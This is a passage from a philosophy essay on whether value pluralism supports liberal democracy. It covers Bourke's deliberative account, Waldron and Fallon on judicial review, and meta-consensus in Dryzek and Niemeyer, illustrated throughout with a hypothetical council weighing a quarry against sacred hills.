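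That comparison also helps the liberal. Berlin and Williams deny that any value wins in every case, but a liberal order does not need such a value if the firmest rights in actual constitutions give way to strong enough reasons. Bourke lets pluralists adopt presumptive rules in particular areas of law after weighing what is at stake there. He objects to giving presumptive priority to a good everywhere just because it is important. But we can read a bill of rights as a collection of rules for particular areas, such as arrest, worship and the press, and a pluralist could defend each rule on its merits. The reasons for each would come from weighing what is at stake in that area, not from incommensurability.

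### Giving incommensurability its due

Bourke's own solution is to ask which institutions would help citizens notice conflicts between incommensurable values and reason about them, rather than to look for a reason to rank liberty or any other good first. He calls this strategy "giving incommensurability its due" and concludes that it supports constitutional liberties and a good deal of public deliberation.

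Bourke reaches this position after rejecting two other responses to the priority problem. Agonists treat politics as an open contest of wills, and Bourke thinks this abandons reasoning in particular cases, where it is still possible. The other response, which seems to suit incommensurability, is to have no general rules and decide every question on its own facts. Nobody could then sign a lease or open a shop without wondering how the authorities would treat it next month, and two people who had done the same thing might be treated quite differently. Bourke therefore wants as much reasoning about particular cases as a society can have while keeping the stable rules that coordination and fairness require.

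Bourke offers three defences against the objection that this is another ranking, with the recognition of conflict at the top. First, incommensurability is a second-order fact about how goods relate to one another, not itself a good, so a state that attends to it does not favour any good over the others. Second, his argument is epistemic, in that he recommends institutions because they help citizens to understand their choices, not because they promote justice or equality. Third, he interprets the rules of a liberal democracy as procedures for helping people recognise and deal with conflicts of value. Freedom of speech may also protect autonomy, and equal votes may promote equality, but on his account these are side effects.

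The first defence holds for incommensurability, which is not itself a good, but not for recognising it. Mortality is not a good either, but a government that spent its budget on getting citizens to contemplate their deaths would be putting contemplation ahead of roads and hospitals. Recognising conflict also takes time and attention, and sometimes requires greater sacrifices. The leaders of a country just out of a civil war might agree to leave the question of an official language alone for ten years, avoiding a public debate because they know that unity and cultural survival are both at stake. Bourke might be right that the country should have the debate anyway, but he would then be putting the recognition of conflict ahead of peace. Similarly, if a river were rising and a council had an hour to decide which fields to flood, giving every value a full hearing would put recognition ahead of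 speed.

His second defence has a similar weakness. The truth of pluralism doesn't imply that a state should arrange its institutions so that people discover it. We also have to think that understanding one's choices is valuable enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Bourke appealed to the same value when he reconstructed Berlin's argument from choice, and decided that it was not enough to support a political priority, partly because hard choices are painful. If that value could not support Berlin's argument, it is hard to see how it can support this defence.

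Calling the rules procedural does not help much, because a procedure's importance depends on its purpose. It also makes some rights look precarious. A hermit who never takes part in public discussion adds little to anyone's understanding of conflicting values, so it is unclear why these procedures should protect him. Bourke wants to protect such people, and says that the state may not force citizens to deliberate, because that would violate their basic right to be left alone. He could keep this defence procedural by arguing that forced participants would deliberate badly, but the right he appeals to limits the pursuit of recognition instead of serving it.

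If readers still think Bourke has compromised on incommensurability, he replies that the compromise is necessary, because without some stable rules there would be no society in which to recognise anything. This is correct, but it justifies having some legal order, not specifically a liberal or deliberative one, because an authoritarian code can also provide stable rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

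Baltzly's worry about how a pluralist state could justify itself to its citizens is a particular problem for Bourke. Many citizens are monists, and Baltzly doubts that they could support a state whose justification requires them to deny their deepest beliefs. Galston answers that the public defence of a government need not repeat the philosopher's reasons for it. Baltzly compares this to Plato's "noble lie", because philosophers would offer the public arguments that they don't rely on themselves. The comparison is a little harsh, since people often support the same law for different reasons. But Bourke cannot easily use Galston's answer, because he wants citizens themselves to recognise incommensurability. A devout citizen could fairly say that these institutions are meant to convince her that her creed is wrong.

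Bourke would do better to admit that his strategy gives weight to a good, namely understanding what we give up. He could then say that this good is important, that most governments neglect it, and that free and deliberative institutions usually provide it without sacrificing too much else. Pluralists can make such judgments, as Berlin and Williams insist, but they have to weigh this good against others.

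### How much support is left

Zakaras's example of a coherent illiberal pluralist refutes the claim that pluralism entails liberalism, since one counterexample is enough. Pluralism does not entail democracy either, because the autocrat with her nine advisers could accept every pluralist claim about values.

Pluralism still gives liberal democracy some support. It removes one of the most common excuses for coercion, that the ruler knows the single right way to live. Combined with ordinary concern for other people's lives, it also makes coercion harder to justify. A monist who suppresses a religious order may think that nothing of value has been lost, but a pluralist may have to admit that she has destroyed something good, and so must show that she has prevented something worse. Zakaras says that whether repression produces better lives depends partly on how well it discourages worthless ones,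 which is an empirical question that his legislators have answered only by assertion.

To get from there to entrenched liberties or equal votes, a pluralist needs a premise about power, for example that officials allowed to decide which lives are worthless will often decide badly or in their own interest. Published rules that constrain these officials then make sense even if liberty has no general priority. I think this is the best pluralist argument for a liberal order, but most of its force comes from the premise about officials, which monists can use just as well.

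Incommensurability does not settle the details of a political order either. Baltzly complains that Galston and Crowder never list the basic values that every acceptable way of life must include, or the ways of life that are unacceptable. He uses same-sex marriage as a test case and assumes, for the sake of argument, that each side speaks for genuine values. Whatever the state decides, it will act against values that some citizens reasonably hold, and a general commitment to accommodating diversity does not determine which citizens those should be. There may still be a right answer, but a pluralist has to find it by looking at what marriage does for couples and how exclusion affects those who are denied it.

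## What liberal rights add to majority rule

Someone has to settle the law on marriage while people still disagree about it, and in Massachusetts judges did. In November 2003 the state's highest court ruled, by four votes to three, that limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated the state constitution. When the state senate asked whether civil unions would be enough, the court said no. Many gay couples felt that the state had at last recognised them as equal citizens. But a pluralist who favours democracy because it gives many people a voice in government may have doubts, since a court of seven judges includes far fewer voices than a legislature.

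A majority can also silence a minority. After ten defeats over the sacred hills, the two councillors could still campaign for seats at the next election. Suppose the other seven now ban protests near quarries and redraw the electoral districts so that the hill villages never win a seat. Both measures pass by majority vote, and the next council hears much less about sacred places. If pluralists value democracy because it lets people with many different values be heard, they have the same reason to stop a majority from silencing some of those people.

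Some rights protect activities other than debate, such as worship. If the council allowed the protests but banned the worshippers' ceremonies, the worshippers could still take part in the debate, but they would have lost what they were arguing for. A pluralist needs a reason to protect the ceremonies as well as the protests.

### Why a pluralist would limit a majority

Bourke's procedural account of rights offers a good argument against the ban on protests. The rights he lists include freedom of speech, assembly, the press and conscience, protection from arbitrary power, and the rights to vote and organise. Most people who think about a decision alone will miss something. One of the seven councillors may believe that the quarry would only spoil a view until a worshipper tells him that her father's ashes are on the hill. The worshipper may not have thought much about the jobs until a labourer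 describes his year without work. As more people describe a decision, they understand it more fully and are more likely to see that incommensurable goods are at stake. Bourke compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that an unpopular opinion often contains the part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks.

This does less to protect the ceremonies, because worshippers who have to give them up can still tell the council what they have lost, and may do so more movingly than before.

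Galston limits what a majority has the authority to decide. In *Democracy and Value Pluralism* (Galston 2000), he starts from the pluralist view that no value always comes first. Democracy is then one value among others, so a majority's approval counts in favour of a law but is not always enough to justify it. For example, a democratic legislature may decide how much money to give to scientific research, but not which theory of heredity is true. Galston cites the case of Trofim Lysenko, whose mistaken biology the Soviet state enforced. He also thinks a government may almost never establish a religion. Consistent with his pluralism, he allows an exception for a community that has to choose between mass conversion and annihilation. He says its government should take up the question urgently and would do no wrong by establishing the religion, although the people could also rightly choose to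 die.

Galston describes a constitution as a "partial ordering" of public values. A community can put certain values first in its public life and leave other conflicts to ordinary politics. This partly avoids the priority problem, because the ranking is one community's decision and not a truth about value in general. *Pluralist Constitutionalism* (Galston 2010) applies this point to Rawls's claim that justice is the first virtue of social institutions. Galston thinks the claim cannot be true everywhere if Berlin is right, but that a particular community may still choose to live by it.

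A community may also choose to put piety first. Galston mentions Iran's constitution, which treats the authority of Islamic law as independent of popular opinion but also records that 98.2 per cent of eligible voters endorsed the Islamic Republic. The idea of a partial ordering does not explain what is wrong with such a choice. Galston defends a presumption that constitutions should accommodate as many individual and group differences as unity and civic order allow. This presumption would protect the worshippers' ceremonies, which threaten neither unity nor order, but it needs a justification other than partial ordering. Arneson's doubt that pluralism provides any such presumption applies here too.

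Crowder's demand for inclusive outcomes protects the ceremonies more directly. A council that lets a minority speak at every meeting and then bans its religion is not inclusive. But somebody has to decide when outcomes are inclusive enough. The seven councillors will probably approve of their own record if they are the ones to decide, and giving the decision to judges may let them overrule the people's representatives. We could accept any of these reasons for limiting majorities without thinking that courts should enforce the limits.

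### Waldron's case for legislatures

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that courts should not have the final say in a reasonably democratic society. He objects to strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute because it violates rights, leaving it without effect. He does not object to courts holding officials to the law. He also respects the case for weak review, as in Britain, where a court can declare that a statute raises a serious question of rights but cannot set it aside. Legislators may not foresee how a law will affect people's rights, and weak review lets citizens bring the problem to everyone's attention.

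His argument applies to a society that meets four conditions:

1. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, with a legislature elected by all adults.
2. Its courts are also in reasonably good order. They are independent and not set up to represent voters.
3. Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. These people disagree in good faith, and substantially, about what rights there are and what they require.

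Waldron accepts that the legislature will pass some unjust laws and that people will disagree about which ones are unjust. He also accepts that people may disagree about the central meaning of a right, not only about marginal cases. Two citizens may both care deeply about free speech but disagree about whether it protects racist abuse.

A rule that a law stands unless it violates rights would not help this society, because its members disagree about which laws violate them. They need a procedure that people on both sides can accept. Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons for choosing one. *Outcome-related* reasons concern how likely a procedure is to reach the right decision. *Process-related* reasons concern who is entitled to decide, whatever the decision is. For example, a parent is entitled to decide whether to punish her child for misbehaving on a bus, even if another passenger would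 decide more wisely.

Waldron sees no reason to expect courts to protect rights better than democratic legislatures. Judges have to deal with precedents and the wording of a bill of rights, which can distract them from the moral question. He thinks legislators can discuss such issues responsibly, and cites the British Parliament's debates in the 1960s, when it liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished capital punishment for murder.

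The reasons of process favour the legislature more clearly. Judges disagree about rights too, and they usually settle their disagreements by majority vote, as in the four-to-three decision in Massachusetts. The choice is therefore between a majority of a few unelected judges and a majority of representatives whom voters can remove. Waldron rejects the objection that the seven councillors shouldn't be judges in their own case because, he argues, whoever has the last word, including a supreme court, judges whether its own view is acceptable. He concludes that giving courts the final say adds little except "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement" and legal argument that obscures the moral issues.

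Value pluralism strengthens part of this argument. If there is no general ranking of liberty, equality and security, legal training cannot have taught judges one. Waldron quotes Ronald Dworkin, a leading defender of judicial review, who admits that the justices' insight into the great moral questions "is not spectacularly special".

Dworkin has another argument, which resembles Bourke's account of rights. He thinks majority decisions are legitimate only if citizens already treat one another with equal concern and respect, so a court makes society more democratic when it correctly strikes down a law that violates the rights this requires. Waldron replies that no society could meet this condition if it required everyone to hold the correct view of everyone else's rights. If it requires only that people take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are, the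 society Waldron describes already meets it. He also points out that we still care who decides when the question is about democracy itself. If only men voted on the rules for elections, women could object to that procedure however good the rules were. Similarly, free speech may be essential for noticing conflicts of value, as Bourke says, but that does not show that judges should decide how far it extends.

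### Whether the public is committed to rights

Because Crowder has doubts about today's democracies, he disputes the assumption that most people are committed to individual and minority rights. People can sincerely support rights in general and still withdraw them from a group they have come to fear.

Waldron thinks this assumption is fairly easy to satisfy, since arguments for judicial review usually presuppose a bill of rights that has some real connection with what citizens believe. But a bill of rights that people adopted in a calm decade is weak evidence of what they will accept after a bombing. Waldron allows that judicial review may be worth its drawbacks "for the time being" in a society with serious failings, but a country cannot easily create an independent and respected court during a panic, when the majority it is supposed to restrain would be designing it. If public commitment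 to rights rises and falls, there is a case for keeping the court in quieter times as well.

A side that loses a vote has not necessarily suffered tyranny. Waldron distinguishes a *decisional* minority, the people who lose a vote, from a *topical* minority, the people whose rights the vote concerns. The two councillors who voted against the quarry are a decisional minority, and the worshippers are a topical minority. If one of those councillors is an atheist who voted no only because he likes the view, the decision may disappoint him, but it does not violate his rights. Waldron thinks the phrase "tyranny of the majority" fits best when the two minorities are the same people, so that a wrong decision harms those who voted against it. He doubts that this happens often in the disputes that reach American courts. For example, both men and women are on each side of the abortion debate.

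The worshippers' position is worse if all of them oppose the ban on ceremonies and everyone else supports it. In a footnote to a 1938 case, the American judge Harlan Stone suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop the ordinary political process from protecting them. Waldron interprets an insular minority as one that shares too few interests with others to build coalitions. The hill villagers might trade votes with farmers who want a new road, but a sect that everyone avoids has nobody to bargain with. Waldron accepts that his main argument does not hold for such groups.

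Waldron does not accept that courts are therefore the answer, because judges may share the majority's prejudice. We can expect a court to protect the sect only if some people outside it care about its rights and judges are more likely than elected politicians to act on that concern. This is plausible if the sect's sympathisers are mostly lawyers and officials, since judges don't lose their jobs for an unpopular ruling. But if ordinary voters are more tolerant than the elite, elections will give their tolerance more influence than courts will. Waldron notes that defenders of judicial review always seem to assume the sympathisers are in the elite.

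Crowder therefore has good reason to reject a general trust in majorities, but his argument does not justify the same trust in judges. Either could fail a minority, which may be a reason to have both.

### A second chance to say no

In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) defends the courts by arguing that judges and legislators should both be able to block a law that people might reasonably think violates fundamental rights. He does not claim that judges define vague rights more accurately than legislators do.

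Suppose a legislature, left to itself, would pass one in five proposed laws that violate rights, and a court would approve one in four. If their mistakes are independent, only one in twenty would get past both. The court improves the result even though it makes this mistake more often than the legislature does.

But if each body also wrongly blocks one in ten harmless laws, the two together will block nineteen in a hundred. Fallon's argument therefore works best if letting through a bad law is usually worse than losing a good one. A pluralist should be wary of assuming this in every area, because a law that a court strikes down may also protect a value. Between 1880 and 1935, American courts struck down about 170 state and federal labour statutes. A judge who thought those laws violated employers' freedom may have believed he was preventing an injustice, but a worker who wanted shorter hours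 lost one of her best protections. Protecting a right can even block something that everyone prefers, as the economist Amartya Sen proved.

Judges and legislators may not make mistakes independently either. If they read the same newspapers and fear the same minority, they will often make the same mistakes, and the second veto will add much less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent.

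Courts might also suit pluralists because they decide particular cases, and pluralists look to the circumstances of a case for reasons. A council deciding whether to close shops on Sundays may think of shopkeepers as a class, but a court hears from one who already closes on Saturdays and can show what closing a second day would cost him. The argument for exempting him may be very strong even if the law is otherwise good. This advantage fades as the case moves up the courts, because a supreme court's ruling becomes a precedent for people in different situations. Weak review could also give the shopkeeper a hearing without giving the judge the final decision.

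Pluralism does not tell judges how to use whatever power they have. Two pluralist judges could disagree about the shopkeeper's case. One thinks she should leave the council's choice alone, because a shared day of rest and religious equality are both genuine values and no formula settles the conflict between them. The other thinks that, without a formula, he should look closely at what the council sacrificed, and he finds that it could have exempted Saturday observers without losing much of the shared day. Both understand pluralism, but they disagree about what a court is for. The legal scholar Iddo Porat thinks there are several ways to apply pluralism to judicial review, as the title of *The Plural Implications of Value Pluralism* (Porat 2009) suggests.

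### Fifty legislatures or one court

Porat was replying to Maimon Schwarzschild, a law professor who doubts that pluralism favours the courts. In *On This Side of the Law* (2009), Schwarzschild says that people could invoke value pluralism on many, if not all, sides of a legal issue. Liberty, equality, tradition and social unity can all be good and still conflict, so lawyers on both sides of a case can usually appeal to at least one of them.

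Schwarzschild worries that courts tend to make the law uniform. In *Pluralism, Conversation, and Judicial Restraint*, Schwarzschild (2001) accepts that judicial decisions sometimes promote pluralism. But American courts form a single hierarchy on constitutional questions, whereas the elected branches are spread across the federal government and the states. When the Supreme Court rules on a constitutional right, it can set one policy for all fifty states. If it stays out, the states may adopt different policies. In *Value Pluralism and the Constitution*, Schwarzschild (2000) therefore thinks that somewhat less constitutional law would leave room for a greater variety of policies and values, at least some of them good.

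Porat finds two strands in this position. One is a suspicion of centralised power, especially judicial power, because it may impose a single outlook on everyone. The other comes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who defended inherited institutions against abstract reasoning. It holds that traditions embody ways of life that modern rationalism may destroy, and that pluralists should help them survive. Porat sees this strand in Schwarzschild's treatment of gay marriage. The two strands are compatible if independent states protect local traditions, but they can conflict, because a state legislature may abolish an old custom more readily than a distant court would.

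Racial segregation is a hard test for the argument from legal variety. Before the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, some American states required separate schools for black and white children and others prohibited them. The Court imposed one rule on every state. If pluralism meant having as many different laws as possible, segregation laws would have contributed to it, and *Brown* would have been a loss for pluralism.

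A uniform rule can increase the range of values that people are able to live by. Crowder's distinction between diversity of values and diversity of cultures helps explain why. Under segregation, a black child in Mississippi gained nothing from her state organising its schools differently from Massachusetts. The law denied her an equal education and equal standing, and it stopped white and black families who wanted to share a school from doing so. Although the country had a greater variety of laws, many citizens had fewer of the goods that make laws worth having.

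Courts that enforce rights can reduce the range of valuable ways people can live as well as expand it. If a court imposed the same timetable on every religious school in the country, it might protect nobody's rights and end some valuable ways of teaching. We have to ask what each rule allows people to do and what it takes from them. Counting laws or jurisdictions is a poor substitute. This test settles the case of segregation, but it helps much less with abortion, where people disagree about whose rights are at stake.

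### The record of courts and legislatures

Defenders of judicial review often appeal to *Brown*. Waldron acknowledges that the courts led the attack on segregation, but he points out that strong legislation, the Civil Rights Act, was eventually needed. In his view, the main difference was between federal and state institutions, not between courts and legislatures.

Legislators have sometimes protected a minority that judges would not. In a 1990 case that both of Galston's essays cite, the Supreme Court allowed Oregon to deny unemployment benefits to two men who had lost their jobs for taking peyote, an illegal drug, in a Native American religious ceremony. Congress responded with a statute that gave religious practice stronger protection. In 1997 the Court ruled that Congress could not impose that statute on the states. The two men's religion was small and had little political power, so one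 might have expected the Court to protect it more than Congress did.

More recent decisions also make it hard to treat courts as dependable guardians of rights. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear complaints about electoral districts drawn to favour a party. If the seven councillors had redrawn the map for partisan reasons, the hill villagers would get no help from federal courts. In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised in 1973. Opponents of abortion think this corrected a serious mistake, but both sides can see that a right that depends on judicial interpretation may last only as long as a majority of the judges support it.

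We cannot tell from these episodes which institution protects minorities better on average. Courts consider a law only after somebody challenges it, so a list of famous cases leaves out the occasions when legislators protected a minority and nobody sued. Comparing countries is difficult too, because strong courts may change how legislators behave. Waldron has heard that American state legislatures are careless about rights because they expect the courts to correct them, but he says he does not know how far this is true.

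The answer may also differ from one minority to another. If the council banned the ceremonies because nobody had thought about the worshippers, weak review might be enough. A court would declare that the ban violated their religious freedom, newspapers would report it, and embarrassed councillors would probably repeal the ban. But if the seven wanted to drive the worshippers out, they could ignore the declaration. Only a court with the power to set the ban aside could then stop them, and only if its judges were willing to use that power.

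## The argument that pluralism calls for deliberation

Courts protect a value only once it is written into a right. If the council cancels the bus to the hill villages, old people there may hardly see anyone all winter, but a judge would probably find nothing unlawful in the decision. Most constitutions give the labourer no right to a job at the quarry either. Rights do little to make anyone weigh losses like these, which make up much of what governments sacrifice in an ordinary year. Bourke therefore thinks that value pluralists have spent too much time on liberalism and too little on democracy. He calls rights a skeleton and wants public deliberation to put flesh on it.

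### From missed conflicts to public forums

Bourke starts from the same point as in his defence of rights, that people easily miss a conflict of values when they think about a decision alone. A councillor who thinks of the bus only in terms of money will cancel it without feeling that she has given anything up. She is more likely to notice the loss if she hears from a widow who takes the bus to see her sister.

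Freedom of speech and of the press allows this kind of discussion but doesn't make anybody join in. Bourke worries about passive citizens, who follow the news and may well *recognise* a conflict, seeing that each option would sacrifice something good, but never *engage* with it by reasoning in good faith about which good should give way in this case.

Voting does not require engagement. A resident can read both sides of the argument about the bus in the local paper, agree that the choice is sad, and then vote as she always meant to. At a meeting that has to reach a decision, somebody may ask her why the widow should lose her bus to keep taxes down. Bourke thinks that working together on a decision makes people consider it more carefully and exposes them to views they would not otherwise meet. Pluralists should therefore want regular forums for deliberation in addition to rights and elections.

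He proposes a wide range of institutions, most of which he takes from other deliberative democrats:

- parliaments whose rules stop a powerful majority from closing off debate
- town meetings and citizens' juries (small panels of citizens who study an issue), with some power to decide or to give authoritative advice
- publicly funded forums at several levels of government, which inform citizens, report their views to officials and sometimes lead to a referendum
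- parties that develop their policies with their members, and proportional representation, so that there are more such parties
- civil associations and a press that keep public discussion going between decisions.

The step from voting to engagement is the weakest in the argument. Some voters agonise over a referendum, and some people go to meetings only to repeat what they already think. Bourke tends to compare conscientious participants in meetings with careless voters. He only needs to claim that forums make engagement more likely, but it would take experiments on deliberation to show whether they do.

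Bourke wants few limits on what people may say in forums, because forums are meant to bring out as many considerations as possible. He thinks the rules should give everyone a turn and stop the powerful from silencing the rest. A monist is free to argue that only growth matters, since Bourke hopes discussion will lead people to recognise other values. He also hopes citizens will be humble, open, patient and tolerant, and he wants civic education to encourage these virtues, but he does not make them duties.

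Bourke makes one exception, which fits badly with the rest. Citizens may not offer arguments that disregard other people's basic rights, or that would violate those rights if the council acted on them. This restricts what people can argue for, although Bourke calls it a procedural limit. Somebody would also have to settle disputes like the one over free speech and racist abuse before the discussion could begin. It would be simpler to let people speak and rely on the constitution to block any law that violated basic rights.

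### What deliberation is for

Most deliberative democrats recommend similar institutions for a different reason. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?*, Gutmann and Thompson (2004) argue that citizens and their representatives owe one another a justification for the laws they impose. Their main principle is reciprocity, which requires people to offer reasons that others could accept if they too were looking for mutually acceptable reasons. The opening chapter, *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, begins with the decision to go to war. Presidents and prime ministers have taken much of the power over this decision from legislatures, but when George W. Bush announced that the United States would soon take military action against Saddam Hussein, he and his advisers still recognised that they had to justify it to the American people and the world.

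Rawls and the American philosopher Joshua Cohen also ask how equals can legitimately coerce one another. For Rawls, citizens exercise political power properly when they follow a constitution whose essentials they could all, as free and equal, reasonably be expected to endorse. Cohen describes an association whose members justify its terms through public argument among equals. He considers an outcome legitimate if and only if they could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Peter calls the article in which Cohen sets out this view early and very influential. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with whether a norm is valid. In his theory, people test a proposed norm by seeing whether it survives the objections of everyone who might have one.

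Bourke wants deliberation because it helps people recognise conflicts of value and engage with them. He has nothing against legitimacy or mutual respect, but he treats them as side effects. This affects what people may say. Suppose a worshipper tells the council that a god lives in the hill. The labourer cannot accept that reason, and Gutmann and Thompson also want reasons to be accessible to people who do not share the speaker's faith. On their account, she should talk about something like religious freedom or her community's heritage. Bourke wants her to mention the god, because otherwise the council won't learn what she thinks it is about to destroy. He adds that secular people usually understand religious arguments but don't find them convincing.

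These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the reasons people may give in a debate from the reasons that justify the decision. The labourer can fairly complain if he loses a job because of a god he does not believe in, but not if he has to listen to a believer. The council could hear every argument and still owe him a justification that does not depend on the god's existence, such as the hill's importance to the people who pray there.

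Bourke also says too little about why the losing side should accept the result. A meeting could bring out every conflict over the quarry and then leave the decision to the three largest landowners. Bourke gives everyone an equal right to take part in the discussion because that produces a greater variety of views, but this doesn't explain why everyone should have an equal vote at the end. To justify that, he needs the premise that citizens are equals, which Gutmann and Thompson, Rawls and Cohen all start from.

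### Whether it should end in agreement

If coercion is legitimate only when everyone can accept the reasons for it, deliberation should ideally end in consensus. Bourke attributes this aim to all four accounts, but most of them qualify it heavily. Rawls requires agreement only on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Cohen says that even under ideal conditions citizens may find no reasons that convince everyone, and will then have to vote. Gutmann and Thompson expect moral disagreement to last, and ask citizens to minimise it by avoiding, where they can, reasons that others would reject. *Why Deliberative Democracy?* does not treat disagreement as necessarily a sign of error, or as a temporary stage before consensus, so Bourke's contrast is too sharp in their case.

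This argument works better against Habermas, who on Bourke's reading hopes that the area of social agreement will keep growing. Bourke replies that agreements about incommensurable goods do not accumulate. If the council spares a hill because the quarry would create only three jobs, its members have not agreed that sacred places matter more than work. They will have to reconsider if another company offers three hundred jobs the following year.

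The remaining difference is how to interpret a split vote. Suppose the council debates one quarry for months, honestly and thoroughly, and then approves it by five votes to four. By Cohen's standard the councillors have fallen short of an ideal, even if nobody is to blame. Bourke thinks nothing need have gone wrong, because work and holiness have no common measure, so careful people can balance them differently, and a majority vote is a perfectly good way to end the debate. Mainstream theorists usually have in mind disagreement between people with different religions or philosophies, but Bourke expects people to disagree because the choice itself is hard, so even a council whose members all belonged to the same church could split.

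Bourke wants decisions to remain open to revision because reasonable people may have voted against them. This is good advice for taxes and bus routes, but a later council cannot restore a hill that has been removed. Pluralists therefore have a reason to deliberate longer, and perhaps to require more than a bare majority, before making an irreversible decision.

### Healthcare and what a calculation leaves out

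Bourke uses American healthcare as his example, writing soon after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. The reformers wanted to cover more people and control costs. About 47 million Americans had no insurance, but Bourke thinks cost came to dominate the debate, and Congress dropped the proposal for a public insurance plan. This is a little unfair to the Act, which also extended public insurance for the poor and subsidised private plans. Bourke accepts that cost matters, since health spending had been growing about two percentage points a year faster than the economy for thirty years. But he objects to cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies by adding up their gains and losses on a single scale, because people who rely on it tend to notice only what they can put on that scale.

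He lists other things citizens should consider: medical need, equality, a fair sharing of the burden, people's responsibility for their own health, and their freedom to choose doctors and treatments. None of these is enough alone. For example, a woman who has lost a breast to cancer may want reconstructive surgery. A rule of paying only for treatment that lengthens life would exclude it. Bourke thinks her insurance should pay, partly out of compassion and partly because it is reasonable for her to want her life roughly as it was before.

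Bourke also imagines a patient with six weeks to live, who could live for six months with a $300,000 treatment that has severe side effects. The patient's need could hardly be greater, but Bourke thinks the benefit is too small to justify the expense. The main argument against the treatment is that it costs about $780,000 for each year of life gained. So Bourke objects only to letting this kind of calculation settle every case.

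Discussion can also change the role a consideration plays. Personal responsibility seems to count against paying to treat people with unhealthy habits, until somebody asks how a doctor could show that a poor diet caused a particular heart attack. Bourke suggests that insurers would do better to reward healthy habits than to refuse treatment.

No health system can hold a meeting about every patient, so somebody has to make rules about which treatments to fund. This is awkward for Bourke, who thinks people can weigh incommensurable goods only in particular cases. He proposes many forums at different levels, each making rules for a fairly small class of cases. Citizens might quickly agree to pay for appendectomies but not for life support for infants born without a brain. They might agree to fund a certain cancer treatment, but then have doubts about giving it to a patient with advanced Alzheimer's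 disease. A forum closer to such cases could refine the rule.

Dividing decisions this way may hide some of the conflicts that Bourke wants people to see. A panel that deals only with cancer will learn a great deal about cancer patients, but it may not notice that its decisions leave less money for mental health. Somebody still has to divide the budget between the panels, and many of the hardest conflicts arise there. Bourke also wants citizens to discuss rationing as a whole, but he expects only rough guidelines from that discussion.

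### Reasoning together about ends

An economist could reply that cost-benefit analysis can include compassion and equality, because researchers can ask people how much they would pay for them. The philosopher Henry Richardson's objection to the method does not depend on incommensurability. In *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard* (2000), he argues that the standard is unintelligent because it takes people's preferences as given, whereas intelligent people revise their aims as they learn what pursuing them involves. Residents surveyed about what they would pay for a shared day of rest, for example, get no chance to work out why they want one.

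In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson argues that citizens should reason together about the ends of policy as well as the means. They can often do this by specifying an end, that is, by stating more exactly what it requires, of whom and in what circumstances. For example, the shop assistant wanted compulsory Sunday closing because otherwise she hardly saw her children. If the town specified the end as time that parents and children have free together, it could let parents refuse to work on Sundays and allow the shops to stay open. The Jewish shopkeeper could then trade, and the assistant would have what she wanted most, without anyone having to work out how much an hour with her children is worth in lost sales.

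This goes further than Bourke's account of engagement, in which citizens mainly discover what is at stake and then balance it. Richardson's citizens may also come to want something different. But specifying an end can hide the fact that one value has lost. The seven councillors might specify respect for the sacred hill as a plaque at the quarry gate, and then claim to have reconciled the two values. The worshippers are most likely to see that this is not what they meant, so the council should not specify the end without them.

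Richardson also points out that legislatures often pass laws with vague aims and leave officials to interpret those aims. An official who decides what counts as "adequate" care is choosing ends as well as means, even if the job looks purely technical. Richardson thinks this discretion needs democratic control, because otherwise people are subject to the official's arbitrary power.

### Agreeing about what is in dispute

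People who cannot agree on a decision may still agree about what they are deciding. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) call this meta-consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*. They distinguish three kinds, each with a more demanding counterpart called simple consensus.

| Subject | Simple consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People agree which values should come first. | People accept the disputed values as legitimate. |
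| Beliefs | People agree what a policy would do. | People accept the disputed beliefs as credible and relevant. |
| Preferences | People agree what to do. | People agree which options are open and how to compare them. |

Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through a World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group put the local community first and wanted to keep the road. Another put the environment first and wanted to close it. A third group also put the environment first but agreed with the first group about keeping the road, because they thought tourism would make more people care about the forest. So people's priorities did not determine whether they wanted to keep the road. Yet no participant was hostile to either value.

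A citizens' jury of twelve discussed five options for a road, from sealing it to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road, and the jurors had come to see the choice as one between closing it and keeping it open in some form. They also saw the needs of the community and the forest as less opposed than they had thought. A single jury is little evidence about deliberation in general, but it shows that people can agree on what the main alternatives are while still disagreeing about which to choose.

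A harder case comes from Colorado, where a mediator brought together sixty to seventy people to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists thought AIDS was a public health issue, and the Christians insisted that it was a moral one. They eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities whose members have a range of moral perspectives. Their recommendations included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay people, which the Christians disliked. Neither side had changed its basic values. When a discussion began about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

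This kind of agreement requires less of people than Bourke does. The Christians only had to accept that public policy could take the activists' values into account. They did not have to believe that basic values are plural, or even that the activists' values were sound. Meta-consensus therefore avoids much of the objection that pluralist institutions pressure devout citizens to give up their creed. But it also gives pluralists less of what they want, because each side could accept the other's measures without understanding what the other stood to lose.

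Every meta-consensus excludes something, so people will argue about its boundaries. Dryzek and Niemeyer would not admit Nazi values, and they warn that accepting racist values as legitimate too early might have weakened campaigns against racial discrimination. Politicians can also manipulate the boundaries, for example by making defenders of human rights look unpatriotic during a war on terror. Dryzek and Niemeyer respond that people should reach meta-consensus through discussion that is as free from coercion as possible. In their revision of Cohen's formula, an outcome is legitimate to the degree that it was structured by a free and reasoned meta-consensus among the people subject to it.

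On this view a split vote can be fully legitimate, which fits pluralism. But agreeing that a value is legitimate does not commit anyone to acting on it. The seven councillors could accept at all ten meetings that the sacred hills deserve consideration and still vote for a quarry each time.

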